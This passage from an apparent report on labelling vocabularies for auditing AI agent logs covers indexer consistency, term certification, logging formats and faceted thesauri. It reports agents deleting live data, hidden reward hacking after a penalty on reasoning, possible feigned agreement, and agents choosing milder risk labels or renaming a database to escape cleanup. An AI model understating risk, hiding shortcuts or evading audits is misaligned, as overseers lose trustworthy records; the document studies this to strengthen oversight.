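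Indexers agree most on check tags, probably because they have to consider these tags for every article and can often read the answer from the text. Funk and Reid also found more agreement on an article's central concepts than on peripheral ones. In an agent's run, "dropped a table" is likely to be central and a side effect on a log file peripheral.

Other studies of MEDLINE found similar or lower figures. *12 years on*, a review of the library's indexing software, lists consistency of 46.1% for 16 articles in 1968 and 48.2% for 100 articles in 1975, both for all headings together. A 1981 study, which left out check tags, found 39% for indexers working by hand and 43% with help from a computer. The review also compares the software's own suggestions with the final indexing. For main headings, consistency was 35% over 673,125 articles. It was 49% in journals selected because the software did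 well on them, which is about as consistent as human indexers had been with one another.

Indexers can apply a term to the wrong cases even when it has a written definition. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from MEDLINE. Of the articles indexed under "Overdiagnosis", 26.8% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. Of those indexed as an "Adaptive Clinical Trial", 46.7% did not use that design. Often they reported one conventional part of a larger adaptive trial, and the indexer had labelled the article according to the design of the whole trial. Agents could make the same mistake by labelling a single tool call according to the purpose of the whole run.

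### Certifying one term at a time

An average over a whole vocabulary doesn't tell an auditor which terms she can trust. Schoenegger and colleagues propose a test for each term separately. They designed it for two agents that send each other messages, but it works equally well for an old and a new version of the model behind a company's agents. For the term "irreversible", it would go like this:

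1. The safety team collects shared events, say 100 past deletions, and gives each one a permanent identifier.
2. It shows every event to both models and asks whether the term applies. Each answers with assent, dissent or neutral. All answers go into a ledger that outsiders can check and nobody can alter.
3. It counts the comparisons, which are the events on which both models gave a definite answer, and the contradictions, where one assented and the other dissented.
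4. It calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, because a low rate in a small sample could be luck.
5. It certifies the term if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold and the models have given definite answers often enough.

The bound in the fourth step is the Wilson upper bound. With k comparisons and an observed contradiction rate p, it is

u = [p + z²/2k + z × √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] ÷ (1 + z²/k),

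where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If there are no contradictions, p is zero and the formula shrinks to z² ÷ (k + z²), or 2.71 ÷ (k + 2.71). With a threshold of 5%, some results are:

| Contradictions | Comparisons | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 5.04% | fails |
| 0 | 52 | 4.95% | passes |
| 1 | 100 | 4.4% | passes |
| 2 | 100 | 5.9% | fails |
| 2 | 118 | 4.99% | passes |

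So a term needs at least 52 comparisons, even if the models never contradict each other. The 95% is approximate, since a term with a true contradiction rate of exactly 5% would have a 6.9% chance of showing no contradictions in 52 comparisons. An exact calculation would require 59.

Coverage is the number of events on which both models gave a definite answer, divided by the number on which at least one did. If both models give a definite answer on 60 deletions, only one does on another 30, and neither does on the last 10, coverage is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. The simulations below required only 10%. An audit probably needs much more, because an event that one model labels and the other leaves blank changes the count without registering as a contradiction.

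Certificates can become outdated, so the protocol's recertification step repeats the test at intervals on fresh events and removes any term that no longer passes. Renegotiation can restore a removed term. The model with more definite verdicts on the term sets its meaning, the other adopts it, and both take the test again. Schoenegger and colleagues call this part a sketch. For company records, a written scope note seems a safer way to set the meaning, because the model with more definite verdicts may just be overusing the label.

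### Results with simulated and fine-tuned agents

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents with six colour terms. They compared how often the agents contradicted each other when using all six terms and when using only certified ones.

| Difference between the agents | Contradictions, all terms | Contradictions, certified terms only | Terms certified, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
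| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The simulation flipped 1% of verdicts at random, so even two identical agents contradict each other about 2% of the time. Certification brought the other pairs down to that level, but it removed much of their vocabulary. With random meanings, 95 of 100 runs correctly certified no terms. The first row is more worrying, since agents with identical meanings still lost more than two of their six terms. Small samples are a likely reason, because a term with a true contradiction rate of 2% passes a test of 100 comparisons only about 40% of the time. Larger samples would allow many more good terms to pass.

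In another simulation, the meaning of a term drifted after certification. The average contradiction rate among certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% before recertification removed the term. Because the average never reached 5%, a team that watched only that figure could have missed that one term had drifted badly.

The test with language models used the two fine-tuned copies of Qwen and six terms for moderating online content. With a threshold of 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the copies to these two terms cut contradictions by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. But the evaluation covered only 50 events, so two terms allowed at most 100 comparisons, and the 2.6% probably represents two or three contradictions. The terms a safety team would miss most, "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", all failed.

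### Rare terms, honest answers and shared mistakes

Schoenegger and colleagues note that rare terms may fail for lack of data. Rare terms can also pass too easily, because two models count as agreeing when both judge that a term doesn't apply. If two models each label 10 of 1,000 deletions irreversible, with no deletion in common, they contradict each other in 20 of 1,000 comparisons. The upper bound on the contradiction rate is then 2.9%, so the term would be certified even though the models never agree on a positive case and kappa is about zero.

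One fix is to count only the events to which at least one model applies the term. But the company in the earlier example had just 40 unapproved, irreversible deletions in a year. Even if both models applied the term to all 40 and to nothing else, the upper bound would be 6.3%, and the term would fail at a threshold of 5%. The team would have to add cases from other years or construct realistic ones.

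The protocol also assumes that agents label events in an audit as they would in their work. An agent could feign agreement, though Schoenegger and colleagues thought this was probably beyond the systems available when they wrote. Training can also lead models to use words in private senses, as when OpenAI's o3 wrote "fudge" in its reasoning and meant "sabotage". But answers can differ without any deception. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 rated 82% of a set of papers favourably when it wrote the reviews, 64% when it saw the paper and its own critique without the scores, and 36% when it saw only the critique. A model's label for a deletion could differ just as much depending on whether it labels the deletion in the middle of a task or looks back on it afterwards. The safety team can check for this by comparing the audit answers with the labels already in the records for the same events.

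Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is right. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, had a model label 32 customer-service runs twice, in separate sessions, from a closed list of 24 actions. The two sets of labels overlapped by 98.2%. When the researchers merged all 24 labels into one, the overlap rose only to 98.6%, so the sessions almost never disagreed about which action they saw. But the researchers had no human labels to compare with, and they point out that a mistake made in both sessions doesn't change the score. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but no more accurate. Software can apply indexing rules with perfect consistency, but when Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) checked MEDLINE records indexed entirely by software, in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*,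 47% had faults that could affect a search.

To find shared mistakes, a company needs a set of cases for which people have agreed on the right labels. Every new model can then label the same set. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example in which the baseline kappa against human labels is 0.61. A fall to 0.58 after a model update passes, but a fall to 0.53 triggers a warning. A small set can reveal a large shift. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100.

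Sunkavalli also used human scores on a sample of essays to correct averages. One change of model had produced a false decline of 133 points, which calibration reduced to 0.1. The models' scores for individual essays still differed from the human scores. A safety team might therefore be able to correct a yearly total, but not to identify which individual labels were wrong. It should have the old model label the set before the switch, because that model may later become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's twelve did halfway through the study.

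## Which labels the surrounding software sets and which the agent reports

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls already has the tool's name, the arguments, the time and the result. If it also manages permissions, it has the approval too. It can write all of this into the record without input from the agent, so these labels can't drift with the model.

The software can't observe why the agent made the request, so the purpose, the reason and the perceived risk have to come from the agent or from a second model that makes its own assessment of the record.

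### One entry, field by field

The agent that dropped a table to free disk space might have left the entry below. The last column gives the best source for each field.

| Field | Value | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 02:14 UTC | software |
| Agent and model version | maintenance agent 12, model version | software |
| Tool | bash | software |
| Arguments | a command that runs DROP TABLE on orders-prod | software |
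| Result | exit code 0 | software |
| Object | orders-prod, table "orders_archive" | software, from the arguments |
| Approval | standing rule 7, no person asked | permission system |
| Action type | data deletion | a rule applied to the arguments |
| Reversible | no | backup system, days later |
| Purpose of the run | free disk space | the user's request |
| Reason for this step | "table looks unused" | agent |
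| Perceived risk | low | agent |
| Assessed risk | high | second model |

A company has most to gain from having the software set the action type, because the agent, left to itself, wrote that label as "cleanup". The tool name "bash" doesn't identify the action, since bash can run anything from listing files to wiping a disk. But a short rule can find "DROP TABLE" in the arguments and set the label to "data deletion", whichever model the company uses. The rule would miss a deletion inside a script if the arguments read only "./cleanup.sh", although the database's log might still show it. A company could also give its agents a narrower tool called "drop_table", so that the name alone identifies the action.

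Finding out whether the deletion is reversible may take days, so it is better to leave that field empty and add the answer later in a new entry that points back to the original.

The software's approval record should name the rule or person that allowed the call. If it stores only "approved", an auditor can't decide for herself whether a standing permission counts as approval.

### What OpenTelemetry fixes

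OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that programs emit about how they run. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation with named attributes. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. A company can therefore receive records of its Claude agents in the monitoring tools it already uses.

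OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the names of the operation and the model's provider when an application creates or invokes an agent. The page lists eight operations, including "chat", "retrieval", "invoke_agent" and "execute_tool". The code that writes the span must use a listed name if one applies, and otherwise may use its own. A note loosens this rule by recommending that a system with its own name for a listed operation document that name and use it. Two systems could therefore follow the page and still name the same operation differently.

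For the auditor, the bigger limitation is that the operation names identify a step in the agent's loop but not its effect on the company's data. Dropping a table and reading a file are both labeled "execute_tool". Greptime (2026), a software vendor that tracks the conventions, notes that since version 1.41 the name of an "execute_tool" span must include the tool's name. That would help if the tool is called "drop_table", but not if it is "bash", which can run many different commands.

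Most other descriptive fields are open. The agent's description is free-form text from the application, and the list of error types has a single entry, "_OTHER", for cases where the code defines no value of its own. None of the attributes for invoking an agent is for its reasons or its view of the risk. These could appear in the chat history, but recording the history is optional.

Fields that software sets can also be wrong or ambiguous. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the code that writes the span may not be able to determine whose model answered, and the conventions require only its "best knowledge". Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts from different sources don't mean the same thing, and recommends converting them to a common basis before they reach a cost dashboard. Having software set a label removes the agent's influence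 on it, but someone still has to define the label.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had no official release by 21 August. In October, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) still described the conventions as in development and warned that renaming an attribute can make a dashboard lose data without an error.

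OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which a team of AI agents writes the recording code for other AI frameworks. The agents inspect a framework, propose how to map its operations to the conventions and implement the plan. A tool called Weaver checks the emitted data against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

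A check like this can catch a misspelled or missing attribute. It probably can't catch code that writes "retrieval" for a step that changed the data, because "retrieval" is a permitted value. The test also makes it harder to separate the software's labels from the agent's, since an agent may now decide what the software records. That is still safer than letting an agent label each event. Engineers can review a mapping once, and any error in it will be the same every time, so they can correct the old records too.

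### What AgentTrace and the Internet-Drafts fix

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) divides an agent's record into three "surfaces", which roughly match the division by source. The operational surface contains the agent's method calls and their results, and the contextual surface contains its interactions with databases, files and web services. The cognitive surface contains prompts, answers and written reasoning.

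AgentTrace wraps each public method of the agent's code in a recorder. The recorder writes a "start" entry with a summary of the arguments, runs the method, and writes a "complete" or "error" entry with the duration. It stores reasoning on the cognitive surface only when the model's answer contains a marked-off block of it, which the recorder extracts. For the contextual surface, AgentTrace uses OpenTelemetry code that modifies common Python libraries while the agent runs, so a database query made through one of them produces a span. If the agent drops a table through a separate command-line program, that action would probably appear only in the operational record.

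Every entry has an identifier, a time and a surface, and AgentTrace checks each entry's structure, but nothing else, against its schema when writing it. "Thought", "plan" and "reflection" are excerpts of whatever the model wrote, so an auditor can easily find all the plans but can't easily pick out the ones that involve deleting something.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a stricter format. Like the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, it is an individual Internet-Draft, which is a proposal rather than a standard. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews it, and the official registries of terms it requests have not yet been created.

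The draft requires every entry to carry one of seven action types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event. Every entry also needs an outcome of "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated". Adding an action type would require a description and a reference to a published specification. This is clearly better for comparing companies than the Birkholz draft, where the status of a tool call can be any text.

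The registry defines the outcome "success" as "Action completed as intended", but the draft also allows entries written before an action runs, where "success means that the action had permission to proceed. High-risk systems must write one entry before each action that changes outside data and another afterwards. A query for successes could therefore count one deletion twice, or count a deletion that had permission and then failed, unless it also filters on the field that records whether the entry was written before or after the action.

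That field is easy to get wrong. In the draft's example, an entry marked as written before a tool call includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which can be known only after the call finishes.

The label "approve" can also mislead. In the same example, a payment agent sends £500 after an entry with the decision type "approve". The draft defines a decision as one the agent makes autonomously, and the example mentions no person, so an auditor who searched for "approve" to find human approvals would get this payment.

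Docker's *Audit record reference* makes the distinction more clearly. Docker sells software for running programs in isolated containers, and its governance product runs outside the agents it keeps records about. The reference lists two separate decisions, "allow", where the software let an action through, and "approved", where someone granted a request for consent. The auditor in the earlier example could use these labels to tell standing permissions from individual approvals.

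The four formats compare as follows.

| Format | Fields with listed values | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | operation, provider | agent description, most error types |
| AgentTrace | surface | thought, plan, reflection |
| Sharif | action type, outcome, time of writing, trust level, error category | tool name, decision type, reasons for escalating or overriding |
| Docker | category, decision, action type | reason for a denial |

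None of the listed values means "data deletion". The closest is Docker's "filesystem_execution", which records the outcome of any action on files. A company that adopted all four formats would still have to write its own vocabulary for what its agents do.

### Hidden arguments

Two of these formats also leave out the best evidence of a deletion. Docker's records omit parameter values. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores the arguments of a tool call only as a hash, a short code computed from a text that can't be turned back into it. The reasoning, if a company records it at all, is also stored only as a hash.

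Commands and prompts can contain passwords or personal data, which is a good reason to leave them out of the record. But under Sharif's format, the entry for the dropped table would show "bash", a hash and "success", without the command that proves the deletion. It could also show a risk score between 0 and 1, which the draft defines as the agent's own assessment.

The draft lets companies keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the entry's identifier. A company could instead apply the rule for "DROP TABLE" before hashing the arguments and store the resulting label. The label reveals much less than the command, and the auditor can still count it.

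### The agent's label as testimony

An agent's own label is evidence, often the only evidence of why it acted, but like a witness's statement, it can be mistaken or self-serving. Restricting the agent to listed terms doesn't change that, because the agent can still choose a false one.

Honest mistakes are perhaps more common. The agent in Antipov's report mistook a production database for a test one. If it had labelled the action beforehand, it might have chosen "test data reset" and "low risk" from a good list and believed both labels were correct.

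Sharif's draft addresses part of the problem by specifying who writes the record. An agent with little or no verified identity may write its own entries, but the draft treats these as weaker evidence because the agent could omit or alter them. At higher levels of trust, a separate component should write the entries, such as a gateway that all requests pass through. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected.

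These measures protect an entry but don't ensure that its contents are true. In the payment example, a gateway recorded a risk score of 0.12 and a confidence of 0.97. Both describe the agent's judgment, and the gateway could have copied them perfectly even if they were far too favourable. The draft names the recorder once for the whole entry. Naming a source for each label, such as "rule", "agent" or "second model", would be more useful to an auditor.

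Having several sources also lets the safety team check the agent's labels with little effort, by searching for entries where the arguments contain "DROP TABLE" but the agent chose something other than "data deletion". The results give a rough error rate for the agent's labels on one kind of deletion. Similarly, one aim of Birkholz and colleagues' format is to help detect inconsistencies between an agent's reasoning and its actions.

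### A penalty on written reasoning

Rewarding or punishing an agent for its labels may change what it writes. The best available evidence comes from a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In that run, a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

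Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words related to hacking appeared, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

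In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though there were only two runs.

An auditor who counted those words would have reported a large improvement while the shortcuts were probably becoming more common. By relying on the model's own mentions, she would have found 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of training but only 63.6% at the end.

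Applying this to labels is an inference, because the penalty applied to free reasoning rather than to a field in a log. A similar penalty seems likely to affect labels too, perhaps faster, since changing one word is easier than rewriting an argument. If a company penalises its agents in training whenever they write "data deletion", they may use that label less often without deleting data less often. A closed list wouldn't prevent this if it also contained a milder term, such as "file maintenance".

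Training can push an agent towards inaccurate labels even without an explicit penalty for accurate ones. For example, an agent might have to wait for a person's approval whenever it reports "high risk", while its training rewards it for finishing tasks quickly. It would finish sooner by writing "medium", so training could favour that label even though nobody intended it.

It therefore seems safer to attach consequences to fields that the software sets. A rule can hold every DROP TABLE command for approval, whatever label the agent gives it. The agent's risk label can still trigger extra checks, but "low risk" shouldn't cancel a check that a rule requires. Where people have established what happened, another option is to reward the agent for matching their label, which removes the incentive to choose a milder one. This could work for action types but would be much harder for reasons, which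 people can rarely verify.

### Labels from a second model

A second model that labels the record afterwards has no task to finish and, unless someone rewards it for favourable results, no incentive to make the first agent look good. It can also use outcomes that the agent couldn't know when it assessed the risk before acting, such as a failed restore two days after the agent dropped a database table.

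Having one model label every agent's records also helps with drift, because the company can replace the model behind its agents without changing the labeller at the same time. When it does replace the labeller, it can run the new one over the old records, provided it has kept them in readable form rather than as hashes.

But the second model may depend on the agent's own reports more than it seems to. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested GPT-4o as a monitor for reward hacking by a more advanced model in coding tasks. The monitor performed much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. If training teaches the agent to leave things out of its reasoning, as in Google's run, the monitor loses some of that advantage.

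The second model also makes mistakes, as Claude did in Anthropic's study by judging that a human was in the loop when none was. The second model can only infer a plausible reason for the agent's action from the record. The agent's stated reason may be false, but it can include information that the record otherwise lacks, such as the agent's belief that the database was a test copy.

A company should therefore store the two assessments in separate fields, so that neither overwrites the other. If the agent wrote "low" for the dropped table and the second model wrote "high", that entry is a good one for a person to read first. Entries where they agree also need occasional checks, because a second model that reads "only a test database" in the agent's reasoning may accept that claim without evidence.

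## Building a vocabulary for agent actions

Rules, agents and second models produce comparable labels only if they use the same terms, so a company has to write one list for all of them. Librarians have had principles for building such lists since the 1960s. In *From ISO 2788 to ISO 25964*, Dextre Clarke and Zeng (2012) trace these principles from a 1967 engineering thesaurus to the current international standard, ISO 25964, and conclude that they have hardly changed.

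### Concepts before words

A thesaurus lets people search in words without guessing which ones a document uses, because each concept has one preferred term and each term stands for one concept. A classification scheme instead gives each subject a code. Searching by code finds everything on a subject if indexers assigned the codes correctly, but most people would rather search in words. Full-text search accepts any words but misses documents that use different ones.

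ISO (2011) defines a term as a "word or phrase used to label a concept", so the concept has to come first. The company's safety team would start by describing a kind of event, such as an agent removing stored data without leaving a copy, and then name it. If the team started from the words in its records, it would have to invent separate meanings for "purge", "wipe" and "prune", which its agents had used for the same thing.

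The team makes "data deletion" the preferred term and lists the other names as lead-in terms that point to it. It writes a scope note and links the concept to a narrower one, dropping a table, and a related one, restoring a backup.

Thesauri mark these links BT, NT and RT, for "broader term", "narrower term" and "related term". The names are misleading because the links connect concepts, not words. Dextre Clarke and Zeng illustrate the danger with a syllogism: Socrates is a man, "man" is a three-letter word, so Socrates is a three-letter word. A program may miss this mistake, though it is obvious to a person. ISO 25964 therefore has a data model that separates concepts from terms and attaches the scope note and the links to the concept. The note and links then stay in place if the company later renames "data deletion". The American standard, ANSI/NISO Z39.19, also covers simpler lists and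 taxonomies, but its 2005 edition has no such model and describes the links as running between terms.

*Moving to a Canonical Controlled Vocabulary Model* (2024), a draft from the US Defense Department's data and AI office (CDAO), names two faults that a team should look for in a finished list. A "collision" is two terms with the same definition, and a "deviation", which the draft later calls "divergence", is one term with two definitions. The draft also warns against definitions that contain more than one concept. "Deletes or archives data" would be an example.

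### Which concepts earn a place

A vocabulary can include a concept because the records contain cases of it or because auditors ask about it. Librarians call the first reason literary warrant and the second user warrant. Literary warrant keeps the vocabulary close to what the agents do. If they spend a third of their time updating packages, the vocabulary needs a term that covers updates, even if no auditor asks about them.

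A sample of the records can easily miss rare, serious actions. If the team draws 10,000 of the company's million tool calls at random, it has only a one-in-three chance of including any of the 40 unapproved, irreversible deletions among them. It would have to read about 72,000 calls for a 95% chance of finding one. If it builds its list from a smaller sample, it may well leave out unapproved, irreversible deletion, the concept the auditor cares about most.

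Some actions, such as deleting a backup or going ahead after someone refused permission, belong in the vocabulary even if no agent has ever taken them. An auditor can report that neither happened last year only if the labellers had terms for both all year.

### Four short lists instead of one long one

The auditor's question combines several properties of an event. The team can record these properties with facets, which are short lists of terms, one list for each property. The labeller picks one term from each list. A single list with terms such as "irreversible deletion of live data without approval" would need a term for every combination of properties.

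| Action | Object | Reversibility | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| data deletion | live data | nothing to undo | individual approval |
| data move | disposable data | restorable | standing permission |
| edit | backup | restored in full | part of the task |
| read only | software or settings | restored in part | refused |
| other | other | lost | none |
| cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell |

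A vocabulary with four facets of six terms each needs 24 terms and their scope notes. A single list with one term for every combination would need 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296. A seventh action would add one term to the faceted vocabulary and 216 to the combined list. Many of the 1,296 combinations would make no sense, such as a read-only action that lost data. With facets, a program can flag that combination as a labelling error.

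The auditor now searches for "data deletion" with either "lost" or "restored in part", and with either "none" or "refused". If she decides that a standing permission doesn't count as approval, she adds that term to the query and runs it again, and nobody has to relabel any records.

VERIS, a shared vocabulary that security teams use to describe incidents, has separate axes for whose actions affected an asset, what those actions were and which asset they affected, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's guide to the system. Anthropic likewise scored the risk and the autonomy of agents' tool calls separately, each from 1 to 10, which showed differences that a single scale for how worrying an action is would have obscured. Automated checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for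 risk.

Combining facets in a query lowers recall, just as combining free-text fields does. If 90% of the labels in each facet are right, a query on three facets finds about 73% of the cases. A combined list wouldn't avoid this, since a labeller would have to make the same judgments to find the right term among 1,296.

### Full entries for two confusable terms

"Data deletion" and "data move" are easy to confuse, because a move usually ends with the deletion of the original.

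| | Data deletion | Data move |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in terms | purge, wipe, prune, remove data | archive, migrate, offload |
| Scope note | Removing stored data, unless the same run first made a copy elsewhere and checked it (then use "data move"). Includes deletions that a backup later reverses. For changing a value in place, use "edit". | Copying data to another place, checking the copy and then removing the original. If the check failed or never took place, use "data deletion". |
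| Broader | system change | system change |
| Narrower | table drop, file deletion | none |
| Related | data move, backup restore | data deletion |

"System change" is a search heading that groups deletions, moves and edits, and nobody uses it as a label. The narrower terms are optional, and software can add them from the arguments of a call.

Each scope note refers the reader to the other term. ISO covers such reciprocal scope notes in a separate section, because a labeller who has opened the wrong entry needs the warning there.

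Suppose an agent copies an old orders table to cheaper storage and drops the original. This is a data move if the agent compared the two copies before dropping the original, and a data deletion if it didn't. If the unchecked copy later turns out to be complete, the event is still a deletion, but its reversibility label is "restorable" and it stays out of the auditor's count. The labeller can choose the action label by checking whether the record shows the comparison, without guessing what the agent meant to do.

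Labels from the object list should likewise describe what the data was, not what the agent thought it was. For the deletion of the home directory that an agent mistook for a temporary backup, the right labels are "data deletion" and "live data".

"Cleanup", the most common label in the invented example, doesn't correspond to a single term. Its entry has to read "use data deletion or data move, depending on whether a checked copy remains". Software can replace "purge" with "data deletion", but a person has to check each use of "cleanup" to choose the right term.

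### Rules for "other" and "cannot tell"

A closed list needs an opt-out, or labellers will have to pick a term they know is wrong. Anthropic gave its labelling model one on every dimension, such as "other" or "not inferable", which mean different things. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* describes a similar distinction in the VERIS categories for affected assets, where "Other" is for an asset that doesn't clearly fit the listed types and "Unknown" is for one that is unclear or not yet known. An "Other" label may call for a new term, while "Unknown" calls for more evidence.

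Splitting "unknown" once more would help. A blank reversibility field means nobody has checked yet, so labellers should use "cannot tell" only when they have checked and found no answer. Blank fields then show how many records still need checking.

"Other" should come with a few words of description. In a standard format for exchanging security incident reports, a sender whose value isn't listed writes "ext-value" in the field and puts the actual value in a companion field, according to IANA's registry of permitted values, *Incident Object Description Exchange Format v2 (IODEF)*. A query can then find all the exceptions at once, and a person can read them.

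Someone on the safety team should read every entry labelled "other" at fixed intervals, say monthly. Recurring similar descriptions suggest a missing term. A single case can also justify a new term if it is serious enough, so there should be no minimum number of cases. Reversibility and authorisation have no "other" because their terms are meant to cover every possibility. If a labeller finds a case that fits none of them, the list has a mistake.

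When some cases are marked "cannot tell", the auditor should report the count as a range. If 31 losses had no approval and the records of another 9 don't show whether anyone approved them, the number of unapproved losses is between 31 and 40. Leaving out the 9 would reward teams that keep poor records of approvals.

### How long the lists should be

Labellers apply broad terms more consistently. For example, two people sorting descriptions of agent behaviour agreed better on 10 broad actions than on 46 narrower ones. But broad terms distinguish fewer cases. If "system change" were a label, two labellers would almost never disagree about it, but an auditor couldn't use it to tell a lost database from a package update.

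Links between broader and narrower terms reduce this trade-off. If a script drops a table and deletes a file, one labeller may choose "table drop" and another "file deletion", but the count of data deletions is the same because both terms fall under "data deletion". A disagreement between "data deletion" and "data move" does change the count, so the team should focus its testing on disagreements of that kind.

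A sensible rule is to split a term only if some audit query needs the distinction and two labellers can make it from the record. An auditor might want to separate careless deletions from deliberate ones, for example, but the record rarely shows which was which.

### A written list, an induced list or an open one

People can write the list themselves, as above, or a model can derive one from the records for people to approve. A third option is to keep the list open, show the agent the labels already in use, and ask it to reuse them where they fit.

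Two researchers pruned an induced list to produce LabelMate's 275 labels. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) automates more of the process, for customer feedback. A model extracts short passages that each make one point, software groups them by meaning, and a second model names the concepts in each group and merges duplicates. It then writes topics with definitions and arranges them in a hierarchy. On product reviews, financial complaints and technical questions, the topics covered 77 to 81% of the extracted passages, compared with 55 to 60% for the next best method.

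That is a clear improvement, but about a fifth of the passages still had no topic close to them. The measure also compares the list only with the data used to build it, so omitting an action that no agent has yet performed can't lower the score. When several quality measures fall short, TaxCE works on coverage last, after distinctness and detail. That may suit a company sorting product reviews, but an auditor looking for rare events would want the opposite order. Mukku and colleagues warn that working from a sample, which requires less processing, risks missing rare topics.

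Human approval only partly solves this. A reviewer can spot a bad term on a proposed list fairly easily, but will have a harder time noticing that a term is missing.

In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) compared a closed list of types with an open one. They had five models turn three documents (the EU's AI Act and two sets of guidance on AI risks) into knowledge graphs, which are networks of things and the relations between them. In the closed version, each thing had to be one of seven types and each relation one of six, all from an existing ontology of AI risks. In the open version, the model made up its own types but was shown the ones already in use and instructed to reuse them. Each model then answered 42 questions about the documents five times, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

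| Model | No graph | Closed list | Open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| Nemotron 30B | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| Granite 4 Micro | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

The open list did slightly better for three models and slightly worse for two. Having a graph mattered more than the choice of list. Each model built its graphs only once, so some of the small differences between the lists may be due to chance.

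We can infer little about counting from this result. A badly chosen type did little harm because the models found most of their evidence by searching for similar meanings and also received the original text of the passages. The same mistake would do a lot of harm in an audit query that filters by label.

In the graphs built with the open list, Nemotron created 47 types, many of which it used only once, while GPT-5 mini created 21. Asking a model to reuse labels evidently doesn't guarantee that it will. With the closed list, by contrast, 47 to 57% of all things ended up in a single type, "risk control", so a search for that type would return about half the graph.

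An open list has two further problems in a company with several hundred agents. Agents that work at the same time can't see each other's new labels, and later agents reuse badly chosen early ones. If the first agent wrote "cleanup", later agents would use it too because they are asked to reuse labels.

A list written by people seems the best starting point for serious actions. A model can read the records and propose terms for common work that is missing from the list. An open list is most useful in a trial period, to find out what the agents do before anyone fixes the terms.

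### Agents that act only through a human-written ontology

A company can also let the vocabulary determine what its agents can do. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes such a design, with working code for healthcare billing and software vulnerability disclosure. An expert first writes an ontology of the field, including its processes and policy rules. The ontology for vulnerability disclosure contains twelve processes, such as developing a patch and releasing a fix. A language model then lists what each process needs to read or change, groups processes with similar needs, and defines a role for each group. Agents or people fill the roles.

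An agent in this design can't change anything shared on its own. It sees only the data its role needs, and it sends proposals to a central program, the meta-agent, which checks them against rules that must always hold. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone would fit the budget, but together they would exceed it. The meta-agent accepts one and refuses the other, then records both decisions, and the rule the refused purchase would have broken, in a log that nobody can alter.

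This removes much of the labelling problem, because the action's name is part of the request and the same program carries out the action and records it. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even if someone has manipulated the agents. But the proof doesn't show that the rules are well written, and the system will enforce a bad rule just as strictly. The proof also covers only changes that go through the meta-agent. A maintenance agent with a general command line could delete files without proposing anything, so the company would first have to replace that tool with narrow ones.

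Earlier research, as Sterling reads it, supports the division of labour. Models are worse than human experts at creating ontologies, though they can outdo novices. On one benchmark, they beat people at reasoning over an existing ontology.

### What a list can hide, and who should own it

The main argument against an imposed list is that it hides new behaviour. An agent's unforeseen action gets the nearest familiar label, so the yearly report looks the same as before. Suppose an agent renames a database so that a cleanup job will skip it. "Edit" would be a correct label, so nobody would have a reason to investigate the change.

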